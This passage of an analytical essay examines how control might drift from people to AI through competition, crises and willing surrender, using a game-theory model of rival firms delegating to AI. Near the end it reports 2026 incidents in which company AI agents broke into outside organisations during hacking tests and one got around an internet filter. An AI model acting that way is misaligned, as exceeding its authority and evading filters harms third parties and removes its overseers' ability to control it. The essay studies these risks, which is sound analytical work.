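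*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The argument works only if AI replaces people in nearly everything. If AI learned to do most office work but not nursing, building or soldiering, governments would still need many people. Given how fast AI has improved, it would be unwise to count on progress stopping there, but a war or a chip shortage could delay it for years.

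### When switching off costs too much

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control but puts more weight on rivalry. It is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They imagine a company where AI first writes emails, then supervises projects and eventually runs supply chains. The work speeds up until only more AI can keep pace. Staff lose the skills they would need to take over again, and stopping the systems would cut off people's livelihoods. An army in the same position can't remove its AI without leaving the country exposed. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions," each of which saves time or money.

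They compare this dependence to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without causing immense harm. The comparison partly weakens their argument, because it shows that people can depend on a technology without losing control to it. People have relied on electricity for a century, and they still set prices, replace power stations and decide where the next line will go.

Unlike a grid, though, an AI that managed supply chains would make decisions about other things. A country might depend on having some AI without depending on any particular one. It would keep a good deal of control if it could replace a bad system with a better one, as it might replace the software that calculates stratospheric injections, but it would lose that control if every available system had the same fault or if nobody could tell which ones were bad.

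### Why rivals delegate when neither wants to

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to let AI run their research without waiting for human approval. Both would most prefer that people keep control at both companies. In the table, each pair of invented numbers gives A's result followed by B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps control** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
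| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will keep control, A does best by keeping it too, because 4 is more than 3. But if B delegates, A gets 0 by keeping control and 2 by delegating. A's choice therefore depends on *q*, the chance that B will delegate:

keep control: 4 × (1 − *q*) + 0 × *q* = 4 − 4*q*

delegate: 3 × (1 − *q*) + 2 × *q* = 3 − *q*

Delegating becomes the better choice for A once *q* is more than one in three, and B can do the same calculation about A. Both may then delegate and get 2 each instead of 4, even though neither wanted to delegate and both acted rationally.

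More competitors make this worse. If A has five competitors, each with a 10% chance of delegating, the chance that at least one delegates is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If one delegating competitor is enough to put A at 0, A would delegate even though each competitor very likely would not.

The table also shows how competition can make delegation hard to undo. Once both companies have delegated, each still has an override and can take back control at any time, but doing so alone would reduce its result from 2 to 0.

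This game is a version of the Stag Hunt, and inspections might be enough to solve it, because each company needs only to be confident that the other is holding back. The problem is harder if the winner of the race gets a big prize. Suppose that delegating alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Then A does better by delegating whatever B does, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, and trust no longer helps, but a penalty would. If delegating cost a company 3 points, A would do better by keeping control in both cases, getting 4 instead of 2 if B kept control and 0 instead of −1 if B delegated.

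Hendrycks and colleagues think that states face both problems. Without a way to verify a pause, each side would keep working for fear that the other was doing so in secret. A state might also hope to win the big prize, which here is lasting dominance over everyone else through AI. They therefore expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. That threat would work like the penalty in the game, though an attack on a rival's data centre could also start a war.

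For a state, losing the race could mean conquest, so competition becomes pressure to survive. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high. Ukraine's drone war is a smaller example of the same pressure, since an army whose signals are being jammed has a strong reason to let its weapons operate on their own.

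The game assumes that delegating gives a company an advantage, which isn't always true. An AI that makes expensive mistakes puts a company at a disadvantage, and a company that waits may do better by learning from its rival's disaster. Rivals can also be required to follow the same rules, as airlines are with collision warnings, so that none gains by ignoring them.

### Nobody decides for humanity

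In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, doubts that it matters much how control passes to AI. He argues that people could not meaningfully control an AI that far exceeded them in speed and sophistication: "we will grant power to it, or it will take it." He wants governments to prevent such systems by limiting the computing power available to AI, and to develop narrower tools instead.

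If Aguirre is right, the prediction is only about how people would lose control, because a society that refused to hand it over would lose it anyway. But he arrives at only two possibilities, that people grant AI power or that AI takes it, because he assumes nobody can keep a superhuman AI under control. If people could keep one in a limited role, refusing to hand over more control would matter. Kaczynski describes another possibility, in which no one grants power and nothing takes it, although many small grants could add up to the same result.

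Aguirre also says that humanity as a whole should decide deliberately whether to build more powerful, independent systems, rather than let a race between companies and nations settle it by default. This would be hard to arrange because no legislature represents all of humanity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. For example, a bank might automate its lending, a hospital its admissions and a ministry its welfare payments, each under its own rules and for its own reasons. Each might still be able to override its own system, but nobody could override all of them together, and the hospital couldn't safely go back to paper if its suppliers and insurers no longer dealt with people.

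Chin and colleagues argue that it can be misleading to say that "we" keep or lose control, because control always belongs to somebody in particular and exists at some particular level. One group can therefore gain control while another loses it in the same event. When a company automates its research, its directors may have more control, while its junior researchers have less and the public has none. A group can also lose control because its members can no longer come together to set a goal, even if no AI gains control.

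Kaczynski also considered a future in which people keep control of the machines. He thought that control would then belong to a tiny elite that no longer needed everyone else's work. That future might look much the same to somebody outside the elite as one in which the machines had control.

### How a crisis could speed up drift

The prediction could be right even if control also drifts to AI gradually, because a catastrophe could speed up the handover that competition causes. If a food ministry passed 5% of its remaining decisions to AI every year, people would still make about 60% of them after ten years. If a failed harvest made the ministry pass on 40% in one of those years instead, people would make only about 38% by the end of the decade, unless it took some back after the crisis. These figures are made up, but the history of emergency powers suggests that taking decisions back is harder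 than handing them over.

Delay also does more harm in a crisis. A minister can reasonably insist on checking every delivery in an ordinary year, but in a famine people may die while she checks. Once the AI has got the country through the emergency, an official who wants to return to the old system has to explain why the country should give up something that worked.

Gradual drift can also make a deliberate handover easier. In the voluntary scenario, people hand over control only if they see no acceptable alternative. After 20 years of automation, a country might have none. If the AI already ran the warehouses and the trucks, the country might not need to transfer authority either. Parliament could still vote to put the AI in charge, but the vote would mostly confirm what had already happened.

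Kulveit and colleagues discuss a similar idea, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Anyone who studied only that event would probably blame it for the collapse and overlook the years of gradual weakening.

### Surrender without danger

Some writers expect people to give up control gladly, even without a catastrophe. In *Pillars To Convergence*, Middleton (2023) argues that the most likely existential catastrophe from AI is a "willing - even eager - sacrifice" of control. Middleton, who had worked in insurance for 46 years, thinks about AI as a salesman would. He considers persuasion the best superpower because a sufficiently persuasive person could talk Superman into protecting them.

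Middleton imagines choosing between a human surgeon with a 96% success rate and a robot with 99%. Most people would choose the robot, which fails a quarter as often. They would do the same with lawyers, and companies would copy the first competitor to succeed with an AI running its business. In his version of 2070, an AI runs for Congress, answers every question better than its human opponents, and wins. People born in 2023 are 47 by then and have taken advice from an AI companion all their lives. Being governed by one feels to them like relief from a burden. Middleton gives a 50% chance that today's society would regard the result as lasting damage to humanity's potential, but he shows no calculation.

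The delegation study by Terrucha and Köbis gives some support to the point about track records. But Middleton's examples fall a little short of a handover, because a patient lets the robot operate on one hip for one afternoon, and voters can remove a member of Congress at the next election. For such arrangements to become permanent rule, people would also have to stop wanting a way out, and a good record gives them a reason to keep a system but not to give up the power to dismiss it.

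His emphasis on persuasion also makes it less clear that people would be "willing". If an AI knew everyone's weaknesses and used them to win consent, people might welcome its rule without understanding what they were agreeing to. Aristotle might not have considered such consent voluntary.

Others go further and think that AI ought to take over from humanity, a position known as AI successionism. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that this is inevitable and that people should not resist it. Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". James Lovelock took a similar view when he welcomed the cyborgs. Successionists don't need a catastrophe to justify giving up control, because they see the end of human rule as a stage in evolution and a reason for pride.

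Few people seem to hold this view, and it would be hard to win a vote on it when nearly half of Americans tell pollsters that AI developers should pause. But successionists don't need a majority if they work at the companies that build AI. Their argument also raises an extreme form of the problem of consenting for other people.

A milder attitude is probably more common. When Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a computer designer he greatly respected, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis had also said that he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Accepting a medical treatment for that reason involves no wish to be ruled, but it shows how someone can be at peace with a very large change if each part offers him something he wants.

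### What AI companies did in 2026

The companies that build AI are the best place to look for drift, because they have the most capable systems and strong rivals. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) had earlier reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May.

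This change took only six months, and no catastrophe or public vote caused it, so it fits the account of drift much better than the prediction. But people at Anthropic still supervised the work that Claude led, so the 26% measures delegation, not loss of control. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, so outsiders should treat the figure with some caution. A rise within one company is also weak evidence about whether governments or hospitals will follow.

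OpenAI described a similar division of labour in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that "people still set our research priorities." Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's staff are evidently still involved in the research, though the company said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would need them less.

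The same companies also paused some training and testing of their AI systems that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

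OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident it had better safeguards.

These pauses count against the strongest claims about competition, because each company stopped even though rivals could have used the time to get ahead. They also show that people still had an override that worked, although it worked late. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and the company worked out that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, so the override was of little use for the nine days before anyone knew it was needed.

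The agents had also exceeded their authority, so the incidents look more like small seizures of power than like drift or a voluntary handover.

The pauses also don't test what Kaczynski or Hendrycks and colleagues were worried about. OpenAI and Anthropic lost time and money by interrupting their own training and testing, but no hospital lost power and nobody went hungry. Stopping an AI that a country relied on for food would be much harder. Stopping was also in the companies' own interest, since an agent that attacks other firms is a legal and commercial danger to its owner. A harder test would be whether a company kept people in charge of an AI that was working well while a rival that had stopped checking its own AI pulled ahead.
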